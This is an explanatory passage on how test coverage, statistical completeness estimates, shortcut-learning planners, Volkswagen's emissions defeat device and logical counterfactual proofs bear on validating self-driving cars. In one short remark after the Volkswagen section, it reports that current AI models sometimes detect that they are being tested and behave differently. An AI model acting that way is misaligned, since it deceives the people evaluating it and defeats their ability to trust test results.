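This is possible because the index counts each parameter on its own. Take only the car's speed, the angle and the distance, which have 7, 8 and 9 bins. Nine runs are enough for a perfect score:

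| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Angle (°) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance (m) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |

In this suite, the car drives fast only when the pedestrian is far away. Suppose she stops in the car's path, and the car takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It stops in time in all nine runs. But from 50 km/h it needs about 28 metres, so it would hit her if she were 25 metres away. A car that reacted in half a second would need only 21 metres, so the nine runs miss an avoidable collision.

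Pairwise coverage is stricter, because every pair of values from two different parameters must occur together in at least one run. There are 8 × 9 = 72 pairs of angle and distance, and each run contains only one of them, so the tester needs at least 72 runs. For three parameters, 72 runs are enough, because the tester can distribute the seven speeds so that each speed occurs with every angle and every distance. At least one of those runs has the car at 50 km/h and the pedestrian 25 metres away. Covering every triple of speed, angle and distance takes 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 runs, and covering every combination of all five parameters takes 15,120.

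If Chandra Shekar and Arab's 512 runs with pedestrians or cyclists were drawn at random from this grid, they probably covered every pair and about 320 of the 504 triples, but only about 3 per cent of the full combinations.

How many parameters a tester needs to cover in combination depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Pairwise coverage exposes the slow-reacting car, whose failure depends on speed and distance. It can miss a car that fails only when high speed, a nearby cyclist and a shallow angle of approach coincide. Such a failure is plausible because Chandra Shekar and Arab found smaller safety margins at speeds above 30 km/h and also at angles of 30 to 45 degrees. An engineer has to know something about how the software works to decide that pairs are enough.

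### Relations between road users

A fixed list of parameters suits one car and one pedestrian, but busy streets have a varying number of road users. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represent each moment in traffic as a graph. Every road user is a node, and lines between the nodes show who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. The researchers drew 18 small patterns, such as a car following another with a third in the next lane, and used a program to look for each one in larger scenes.

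They compared 17,000 scenes recorded in six American cities with 2,050 scenes that they had generated in CARLA:

| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A vehicle pulling out of the lane ahead at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

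The simulated scenes had too much simple following and too little of what makes junctions difficult. This reflects how the researchers filled the simulated roads with traffic rather than a limit of CARLA itself. A tester can find such an imbalance by comparing the test suite with recorded traffic, but not from the percentage of bins covered alone.

The 18 patterns accounted for only 62 per cent of the road users. The other 38 per cent were in arrangements not on the list. Few coverage studies report such a figure, though it is useful for showing how much the categories miss. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar graphs close together, so that a tester can look for recorded scenes that resemble no simulated one. This method does not need a list of patterns, but it is still limited by what the graph records. The network receives each road user's type and speed,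 whether it is at a junction, whether it has just changed lane, and the relations and distances between road users.

### When the simulator invents the scene

With learned simulators, which generate scenes from a prompt, a tester can't assume that a test contained what they asked for. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles in it. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore distinguish the conditions a tester requested from those that occurred, and count only valid evidence. They exclude events that the simulator caused by mistake, and they count repeated failures only once when measuring variety. If R is the set of requested conditions and V the set for which there is valid evidence, then:

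valid coverage = number of conditions in both R and V / number of conditions in R

Their score combines coverage of single categories with coverage of pairs of categories, such as type of interaction and level of risk. They include pairs because they think failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour.

They applied the method to 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, all of them collisions or hard braking. Only 230 were valid failures of the driving system, and another 299 were valid events in which the danger was real. The remaining 690 were artefacts of the simulation. An emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated map, for instance, is no evidence about how a car drives. The researchers then compared ways of choosing 100 events from this pool:

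| Basis for choosing | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk alone | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| Coverage, risk and realism, with penalties for artefacts and repetition | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Selecting tests for coverage alone gave the highest coverage but the worst evidence. The combined method's success is partly built into its design, because it penalises the same artefacts that the researchers then counted. Their check of the labels is more informative. In a sample of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41 per cent of cases, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates, not artefacts. Two failures are duplicates if they are of the same kind, so even a careful audit depends on someone's judgement about which situations are of the same kind.

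Cui and colleagues also made 360 attempts to test two driving programs in DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images. Of these, 304 ran in full and 56 only in part. In one group of 15 attempts, the driving program never responded, so a count of attempts would include 15 tests that never took place.

A coverage score can even fall when the tests get better. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) describes simulations of an automated car on a straight road with one to five pedestrians. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making more often stepped in front of the car while it could still avoid them, which is what a useful test requires. But each run ended as soon as this happened, so these pedestrians produced fewer situations and coverage went down.

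### From one test to its neighbours

All these scores count a bin as covered after one test. A pass is evidence about the rest of the bin if we know a limit on how quickly the car's behaviour can change as the test parameters vary.

Let M(x) be the distance that the car has to spare when it stops in scenario x. Suppose that M changes by at most L for each unit by which x changes. A test at x₀ that ends with some distance to spare then rules out a collision in every scenario for which:

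|x − x₀| < M(x₀) / L

For the car that reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s², stopping distance grows by at most 0.83 metres for each extra km/h at speeds up to 50 km/h. If the car stops with 3 metres to spare at 45 km/h, it would also stop in time at every speed up to 48.6 km/h. One test thus supports a claim about infinitely many untested scenarios, because L is based on knowledge of the mechanism that the test alone could not provide.

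The number of tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose that the tester divides the range of each into five intervals and tests the middle of every combination:

| Parameters | Tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 15 | about 30.5 billion |

Chandra Shekar and Arab's simulations took 20 to 25 seconds each. At that rate, one computer would need about seven years to cover ten parameters, and a thousand computers would need about two and a half days. For fifteen parameters, the thousand computers would need about 22 years. Five intervals per parameter is also coarse, and halving the width of each interval would multiply the number of tests for ten parameters by 1,024. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* compares the number of scenarios that would match the required test mileage with the number that engineers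 could feasibly simulate, and finds that they differ by about a factor of ten.

More computers would narrow that gap, but they would not supply L. L follows from physics for brakes, but for a learned perception system it is usually unknown and may be enormous. Suppose the software discards any detection with a confidence score below 0.5. If a pedestrian stands ten centimetres further to the left, her score might drop from 0.51 to 0.49. The car then no longer brakes, and its margin goes from several metres to a collision. A change of label can have the same effect if the software predicts one path for a cyclist and another for a parked vehicle.

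The raw output of a neural network is usually continuous, so its rate of change has some limit in principle. But imperceptible changes to an image can alter the network's answer, so the region that one test covers may be tiny. If that region is a tenth as wide in each of three parameters, the tester needs a thousand times as many tests.

Betschinske and colleagues report that behaviour is not always smooth between tested values, and that a survey of the field found no method to ensure that it is. A tester can look for abrupt changes by adding tests between neighbouring values, especially where the results differ, but a narrow band of failures can still lie between the added tests. The survey also found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough.

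### The chance of something new

A statistical approach avoids the assumption of smoothness by estimating how likely the next situation is to be of a type that nobody has recorded. The best-known estimate is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If there are N observations, and N₁ types have occurred exactly once, then:

chance that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, we can remove one observation from the collection at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type is new to the rest of the collection only if that type had occurred exactly once. The chance of picking such an observation is N₁ / N.

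Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and 40 types of encounter occur only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of an unrecorded type is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. If another 15 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.56 per cent. At 1,000 encounters a day, the operator should expect about four a day of types the fleet has never recorded.

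Like the mileage calculation, the estimate assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the same traffic as the next one. It also assumes that someone has sorted them into types correctly. An unseen type may be harmless, and the fleet may handle a type badly even after seeing it.

The choice of types matters even more. If the only types are "adult" and "child", each occurs thousands of times, and the estimate is zero. If the exact position and clothing of each pedestrian count, every encounter is its own type, and the estimate is 100 per cent. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but predicting failures requires types within which the car behaves similarly. To find them, the tester again has to know how far the car's behaviour carries over from one case to the next.

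### Has every type of scenario turned up?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask when engineers have collected enough driving data to include every type of scenario. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers a child must buy to complete an album. They add an imaginary type, which occurs with probability p, to the known ones and simulate random draws until all have appeared. If the real collection contains more scenarios than the number of draws that was enough in 95 per cent of simulations, and none is of a new type, they regard the list of types as complete down to frequency p.

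When p is much smaller than the frequency of any known type, the number of observations needed for 95 per cent confidence is about 3/p, the same as the zero-failure bound in the mileage calculation. For 99 per cent confidence it is about 4.6/p. Hauer and colleagues give an invented example with 50,000 observations of motorway traffic and 45 known types. That is enough to be 99 per cent confident that no type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 is missing, which takes 46,561 observations. For a frequency of 1 in 100,000, it would take about half a million.

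Many rarer types may still be missing, and together they can matter. If traffic contains 1,000 types that each occur once in 200,000 observations, about 780 of them would not have appeared after 50,000 observations. These missing types would make up about 0.4 per cent of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate would be close to this share, because about 195 of the other types would have occurred exactly once, and 195 / 50,000 is also about 0.4 per cent.

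Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the coupon method to recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes into categories and varied the number of categories. The table gives the observations needed for 95 per cent confidence that no type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 is missing:

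| Categories | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The researchers' 9,841 training scenes were more than twice what they needed for 64 categories, but only a third of what they needed for 128. Hauer and colleagues' conclusion that the number of categories hardly matters holds only while every known category is more common than the imaginary one. Finer sorting creates rare categories, which take the longest to turn up. Roßberg and colleagues say that they have no reliable way to choose the right number. Their network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, even if the scene is of a completely new kind.

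Both methods depend on where the data come from. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that engineers keep adding scenarios from road data and generators but have no established method for telling when they have enough.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

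On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the software first classed her as a vehicle. A car would normally have plenty of time to stop in 5.6 seconds. At 70 km/h it would cover 109 metres in that time, but would need only about 46 metres to stop if it reacted in a second and braked at 7 m/s². But the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict her path each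 time. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. The police had found that the human supervisor was watching a television show.

The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this was a failure of receptivity, because the system registered an object but not the fact that gave it reason to stop.

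A tester could run all 15,120 combinations of Chandra Shekar and Arab's parameters at marked crosswalks. The suite would cover every value, pair and triple, but software with this flaw could still pass, because where a person crosses is not one of the parameters. Mühlenstädt and Bause's graph wouldn't reveal the gap either, since it doesn't record whether a pedestrian is on a crosswalk. If the tester sorts encounters by parameters that leave out the crosswalk, the Good–Turing estimate can also be close to zero despite the gap.

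Thinking of the missing parameter, crosswalk or no crosswalk, is harder than adding it, which would only double the grid to 30,240 combinations. If the people who design the software also draw up the test categories, they are likely to overlook the same things in both. More data would not necessarily help. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so any large set of city recordings will contain examples, but these affect the score only if someone has made a category for them.

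### Drawing categories by reasons

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) relies less on physical parameters and more on categories that people find meaningful. It uses 95 types of conflict from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, a large American study of everyday driving. In one type, a driver swerves to avoid an object and hits another vehicle. People label clips of about ten seconds, and an AI model that interprets images learns from the labelled clips and labels many more. A smaller model then learns to predict the labels from data that the car's own perception software has already computed.

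Labelling this way takes little work, but if the car's perception software discards whatever distinguishes a person from the background, the coverage model can't recover it. The researchers also select clips by signs such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision, so a car that blocks an ambulance without coming close to anything may produce no clip. Most of the 95 types describe how vehicles' paths meet, which is closer to geometry than to reasons.

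A tester could instead begin with the reasons to slow down, stop or give way, such as a person about to enter the car's path, an ambulance that needs to get past, or a police officer signalling drivers to stop. The first category would have included Herzberg wherever she crossed. Within it, the tester would vary details that should make no difference, such as the presence of a crosswalk, and check that the car responds every time. This approach also fits the working rule taken from Todd and Tognazzini, that the tests must include every reason the claim covers.

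The wording of the reasons matters a great deal, however. A list of traffic rules such as "Pedestrians have priority at crosswalks" would have left Herzberg out, just as the software did. "Someone might get hurt" would include her, but it is so broad that a single test in sunshine would count as covering it. The best compromise is probably to define each category by a broad reason, so that no relevant case is left out, and then divide it by anything that might affect whether the system recognises the reason. To make that division, the tester needs physical parameters and some knowledge of the software.

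Reasons also occur together. A child may step out while a lorry is following close behind, which gives the vehicle one reason to brake hard and another not to. A list of 20 reasons has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Testing all the pairs is feasible, but somebody has to decide which reason should prevail in each pair before setting a pass criterion.

No list of reasons is certain to be complete, but testers can look for gaps. They can have the list written by people who had no part in designing the software. They can then report how many recorded encounters fit none of its entries, as Mühlenstädt and Bause did for their patterns. They can also apply the Good–Turing estimate to reasons by counting those that appear only once in a large sample of traffic. People would have to sort that sample without relying on the vehicle's labels. Herzberg, for example, was labelled "vehicle", "bicycle" and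 "unknown object".

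## Passing a test without the response it was meant to reveal

In two well-documented cases from the car industry, systems passed a test without the response the test was meant to reveal. In the first, small neural networks with no information about other road users planned paths about as accurately as the best systems. In the second, Volkswagen's engine software detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only while the test was running.

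### Planning a path without seeing the road

In an open-loop test of planning, the system receives what a human-driven car's sensors recorded up to some moment, and plans the next few seconds. The tester then measures how far the planned positions are from where the human drove. Many researchers run this test on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner called AD-MLP that receives only 21 numbers, which give the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A small network turns these into a path for the next three seconds. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading system that uses cameras. Its collision rate was slightly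 higher, at 0.19 per cent compared with 0.14, but that is a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

AD-MLP had some help. The researchers set the command to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car went on to move more than 2 metres sideways within three seconds, so the input contained a hint about the answer. Without the command, the error rose to 0.35 metres. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, kept the command but removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. They compared the resulting planner, Ego-MLP, with VAD and another leading system, UniAD:

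| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Blank images reduced VAD's object-detection score to zero but added only 9 centimetres to the average error of its planned paths. When Li and colleagues instead kept the images and halved the speed reported to the planner, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD's plans did depend somewhat on the images, since collisions and paths off the road became more common without them, but the average error, which is the usual measure of success, barely reflected this.

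A planner can do well on nuScenes without responding to what is on the road, partly because 73.9 per cent of the data consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Another reason is that the human driver has often already responded. Suppose the driver sees a pedestrian and starts braking at 3 m/s². In a sample taken just before, a planner that assumes constant speed puts the car 13.5 metres too far along after three seconds. In a sample taken half a second later, the car's deceleration is among the inputs, and a planner can get nearly the right path by assuming that the deceleration will continue, without responding to the pedestrian.

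### Letting the plan take effect

In a closed-loop test, the car follows the system's plan, so no human driver corrects the system's errors before it plans again. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that open-loop errors do not predict closed-loop performance, partly because small errors accumulate.

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to recreate 800 traffic scenes from 15 Beijing junctions. As might be expected of a planner that cannot see the scene, AD-MLP completed only 1 per cent of its closed-loop runs successfully, against 35 per cent for VAD and 47 per cent for UniAD. It also failed the open-loop version, with an average error of 8.36 metres against VAD's 0.89. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests can be informative if the scenes are hard enough.

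Hard scenes can't fully explain AD-MLP's error, which was already 4.98 metres after one second. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² throughout that second ends up only 4 metres short of where constant speed would have taken it, so a planner that used only the current speed should have done better than AD-MLP. This suggests a problem with AD-MLP's training on the 400 available clips as well as its lack of visual input.

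Nor does closing the loop always expose a blind planner. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of a driving model with different inputs and tested them on 14 types of scenario from another dataset, nuPlan. Other traffic did not react to the car. Over three seconds, the closed-loop scores out of 100 were:

- 92.4 for the version with cameras, written reasoning, and data on the car's motion and route.
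- 92.5 for the version with the motion and route data only.
- 79.2 for the version with cameras and written reasoning only.

The blind version could match the full one because, over so short a time, the car's own motion and route indicated what it had to do in most of these scenarios.

A car may also pass a closed-loop test because of some other part of the test system. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 simulated routes, and finds that its controller steers towards the next target point, overriding the model under test. If the car then stays on its route, the controller may be the reason.

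### Adding a pedestrian to a real scene

A more direct method is to change only the reason. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into camera images from real drives. They placed each object where the recorded car would be half a second to two seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, and an ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images.

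They tested six recent models and scored each one's plans with and without the object in view. The table gives the gain in safe plans, in percentage points, when the object was two seconds away. A safe plan avoids an at-fault collision and, where map data allowed the check, stays on the road. Each model faced scenes from a dataset used in its training:

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
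|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

Even in the best of these results, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62 per cent of the plans were unsafe. Excluding cases in which hard braking could not have prevented a collision made little difference. The test is open-loop, so it doesn't show whether a car that reacts weakly at first would brake harder in its next plan, though with two seconds or less left it would have little time to do so.

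ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each stage of its training. Across these versions, its ordinary driving score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h its gain for stationary cars fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first two versions also use different path-planning components, so training may not account for all of the first drop. Still, a developer who watched only the ordinary score would have seen steady progress while the model became less responsive to obstacles.

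The fault was fairly easy to repair. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained the path-planning component of an earlier version of ReCogDrive on edited scenes and left the component that interprets images unchanged. The average gain across all objects and distances rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. The image component had probably been registering the obstacles all along, so the main failure was in what Fischer and Ravizza call reactivity.

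How the car should respond to an inserted object depends on the situation, so *ExceptionDrive* (2026), another test of this kind, specifies acceptable responses for each hazard. The car may need to stop if a vehicle blocks the lane, or steer around the same vehicle if there is room alongside.

### Stated reasons and planned paths

AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and the Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which combine image recognition, language and path planning in one system. Some output their reasoning as text before planning a path, for example that a pedestrian is entering the crossing and the car should slow down. If the path were based on this text, a tester could use the text to identify which reasons the car had responded to.

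In *ReactBench-AD*, the Alpamayo models usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop for a pedestrian inserted into the scene, but in most cases the paths they planned did not slow the car enough to avoid her. Theodoridis and colleagues then swapped the texts for the edited and original scenes. When the object was in view, plans were safer with the text written for the edited scene, so the text had some effect. Having the object in view had a larger effect, and even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models still collided in most cases.

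Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the meaning of the text while keeping the images fixed. They might replace an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. They subtracted the effect of merely rewording the text, then compared what remained with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3 per cent. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved these two models' paths about five times as much as changing its meaning did. They seem to depend more on having some text there than on the particular reason it gives.

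A match between text and path does not show that one caused the other. AutoVLA's path went to the side named in its text in 187 of 202 cases, but both could follow from the driving instruction that the model receives. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than chance. This figure may understate the model's consistency, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. If a car moved left around a lorry on a right-hand bend, as its text said it would, the case would count as a mismatch because the path ended to the right.

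A model's ability to answer questions about causes is no better a guide to how well it drives. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The correlation between correct answers and path error was about −0.1. With only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but the result does not support certifying a car based on its answers.

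### Volkswagen's second calibration

Laboratory staff test a car's emissions on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds. The wheels turn, but nobody needs to steer. In its notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The EPA said these inputs closely matched the official test procedure.

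When the software detected a test, it turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The notice to Volkswagen covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records.

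Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the scheme. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators found the high emissions in both older and newer designs and demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration, or set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

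The laboratory tests had accurately shown that the cars ran clean on the rollers, and repeating them a thousand times would have produced a thousand more passes. The mistake was to infer that the cars would also run clean on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers built the detection in, but a system that learns from data could learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. Current AI models sometimes show signs of detecting that they are being tested, and they may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

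### Many rules fit one record

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines an operation called "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. When she meets 68 and 57 for the first time, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing in her past behaviour or her mind makes it true that she meant plus all along. A tester can set aside this puzzle about meaning and keep the weaker point that a finite record cannot distinguish between rules that differ only outside it. Volkswagen's software followed a rule of the same form as quus, applying full emission controls when signs of the test were present and weaker controls otherwise.

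The number of such rules is enormous. Suppose a car passes 1,000 of the 15,120 combinations in Chandra Shekar and Arab's grid. It could pass or fail each of the other 14,120, so the record fits 2^14,120 patterns of results, and the car passes every combination in only one of them.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that two systems could be exactly alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and yet differ in whether that behaviour is intelligent, because different processes produce it. His best-known example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and prints the next line. It would converse like a person, but Block thinks the intelligence belongs to the people who compiled the list, not to the machine. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that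 the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a tester who knew what to look for could detect this from its behaviour alone.

A driving system built like Block's machine would store a separate response for every situation. If every entry were right, the system would always respond correctly. But a tester who saw it stop for a child 20 metres away could not infer that it would stop for a child 21 metres away, because no common process connects the two entries. Block's example therefore matters even to testers who care only about behaviour, because the process behind the behaviour determines how far they can generalise from a test result.

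### Narrowing the options

Simplicity is a reasonable guide when the alternative has an exception that nothing explains, so we can prefer plus to quus. But AD-MLP follows a very simple rule, roughly "continue as before", and an observer who preferred the simplest explanation of a car's good scores in nuScenes would have had some reason to suspect that the car was ignoring pedestrians. Training can also favour a simple cue over the intended one, as it did for the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. Volkswagen, by contrast, adopted a rule that was more complicated than honest emission control. To judge a system by simplicity, we therefore also need to know how and why someone built it.

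Knowing the design can rule out far more. AD-MLP's list of 21 inputs shows, without any test, that it cannot respond to a pedestrian except through her effect on the car's own motion. For a network that receives camera images, the list of inputs shows only that a response is possible, so researchers have to examine the network's internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a method that edits a traffic light or a pedestrian in an image and traces the change through the network's internal features to the planned path. If the features that change also respond to pedestrians in other images, there is some reason to expect a similar response in untested scenes. For conventional software such as Volkswagen's, someone with access to the code could have found the switch by reading it.

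Testers can also choose the tests after the developer has frozen the software. Suppose they draw 1,000 of the 15,120 combinations at random and the software passes them all. By the zero-failure calculation, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than about 0.3 per cent of the combinations, or about 45. This holds even if the software is a lookup table, because the calculation relies on the random draw and not on similarity between cases. It would not apply if the developer had known the 1,000 combinations beforehand, because the developer might have tuned the software to them.

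Even if test cases are drawn at random, 45 failures could remain, and they could all involve children in dark coats. A random sample also tends to reproduce any imbalance in the collection it comes from. A fresh sample from nuScenes would again consist largely of straight driving, so AD-MLP could score well on scenes that nobody had chosen in advance. If every test takes place on rollers, choosing the speeds at random might not remove the signs that a test is under way.

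### Which change exposes which fault

A planner that uses a shortcut responds to something that usually accompanies the reason, such as the human driver's braking. A system that recognises tests may respond to the right reason, but only while the signs of a test are present. The two faults call for different changes:

| Change | Shortcut | Recognition of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove the reason, keeping the cue and the test setting | Behaviour hardly changes, which exposes the fault | Behaviour changes as it should, so the fault stays hidden |
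| Remove the signs of a test, keeping the reason and the cue | Behaviour hardly changes, so the fault stays hidden | Behaviour changes, which exposes the fault |

Inserting pedestrians into images exposed the weak reactions of the models in *ReactBench-AD*, but it would not expose a car that brakes for every pedestrian on a test track and for fewer in traffic. Driving on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but a planner that copies the motion of a human-driven car could do well on recordings from any road, as long as the human driver was responding to what happened there.

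A model trained on edited images might learn to brake for traces of the editing instead of for the hazards. It could then pass tests that use edited images but fail to brake on the road, where those traces are absent. To guard against this, Theodoridis and colleagues retrained ReCogDrive with some scenes in which objects were inserted beside the car's path and braking was unnecessary. They also tested it on 308 unedited images with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the reported speed of the model's own car. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8 per cent before retraining to 54.2 per cent afterwards, so the model had learned to do more than detect editing.

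Removing every sign of a test is harder with a physical car. The researchers in West Virginia could measure exhaust on an ordinary journey because a diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs. But a child very rarely steps out in front of a given car, so testers have to stage the event. They need a dummy, a rail and usually a closed road, and the car's software might recognize any of these as signs of a test.

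## Questioning a car's decision by logical proof

An investigator who has a car's code can find out what its software would do if a child stepped out, without staging a physical test. The code determines the software's response to every possible input, so the investigator can treat a question about untested situations as a problem in logic. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid that does this for decisions that led to a crash. They took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer may ask a driver what she would have done if things had been different. Within certain limits, the tool covers every situation in a stated range, so it can prove that a claim holds for all of them.

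### From a log entry to a proof

The tool needs the program, a log of the program's inputs and a question from a human investigator. It works in four steps:

1. The investigator picks the moment in the log when the car made the decision in question. The log entry becomes a list of equations: the other car's position was 1.376, its right indicator was on, and so on.
2. The investigator loosens some of the equations, for example to allow any position from 1.0 to 1.5. The result is a formula, φ, that describes a family of situations. The tool excludes the one that actually occurred. A second formula, β, describes a behaviour, such as moving off.
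3. The tool runs the program by symbolic execution. An ordinary run starts with a value for each input, but symbolic execution leaves the loosened inputs as unknowns. Wherever the code branches, it follows each branch that φ allows and records the condition for taking it. Each complete route through the code is called a path. A third formula, Π, describes what the program does on every path.
4. A solver combines the formulas. A solver is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

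An investigator can ask the tool to confirm what the car actually did. Questions about what it would have done in other situations come in two kinds, a distinction that Judson and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis:

- Might the car have done β? The solver looks for a situation that satisfies φ, Π and β.
- Would the car have done β in every case? The solver looks for a counterexample, which is a situation that satisfies φ and Π but not β. If it proves that none exists, the answer is yes.

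Suppose a very simple program has three paths:

| Other car's signal | Other car's distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Any | Move |
| Not right | More than 20 m | Move |
| Not right | 20 m or less | Wait |

An investigator can ask whether the car would have moved whatever the signal, with the other car 10 to 30 metres away. The solver finds a counterexample on the third path, such as a left signal at 15 metres. If the investigator narrows the range to 21 to 30 metres, a counterexample would need a distance of at least 21 metres and at most 20, which is impossible. The car would therefore have moved at every distance in that range, including those nobody tested.

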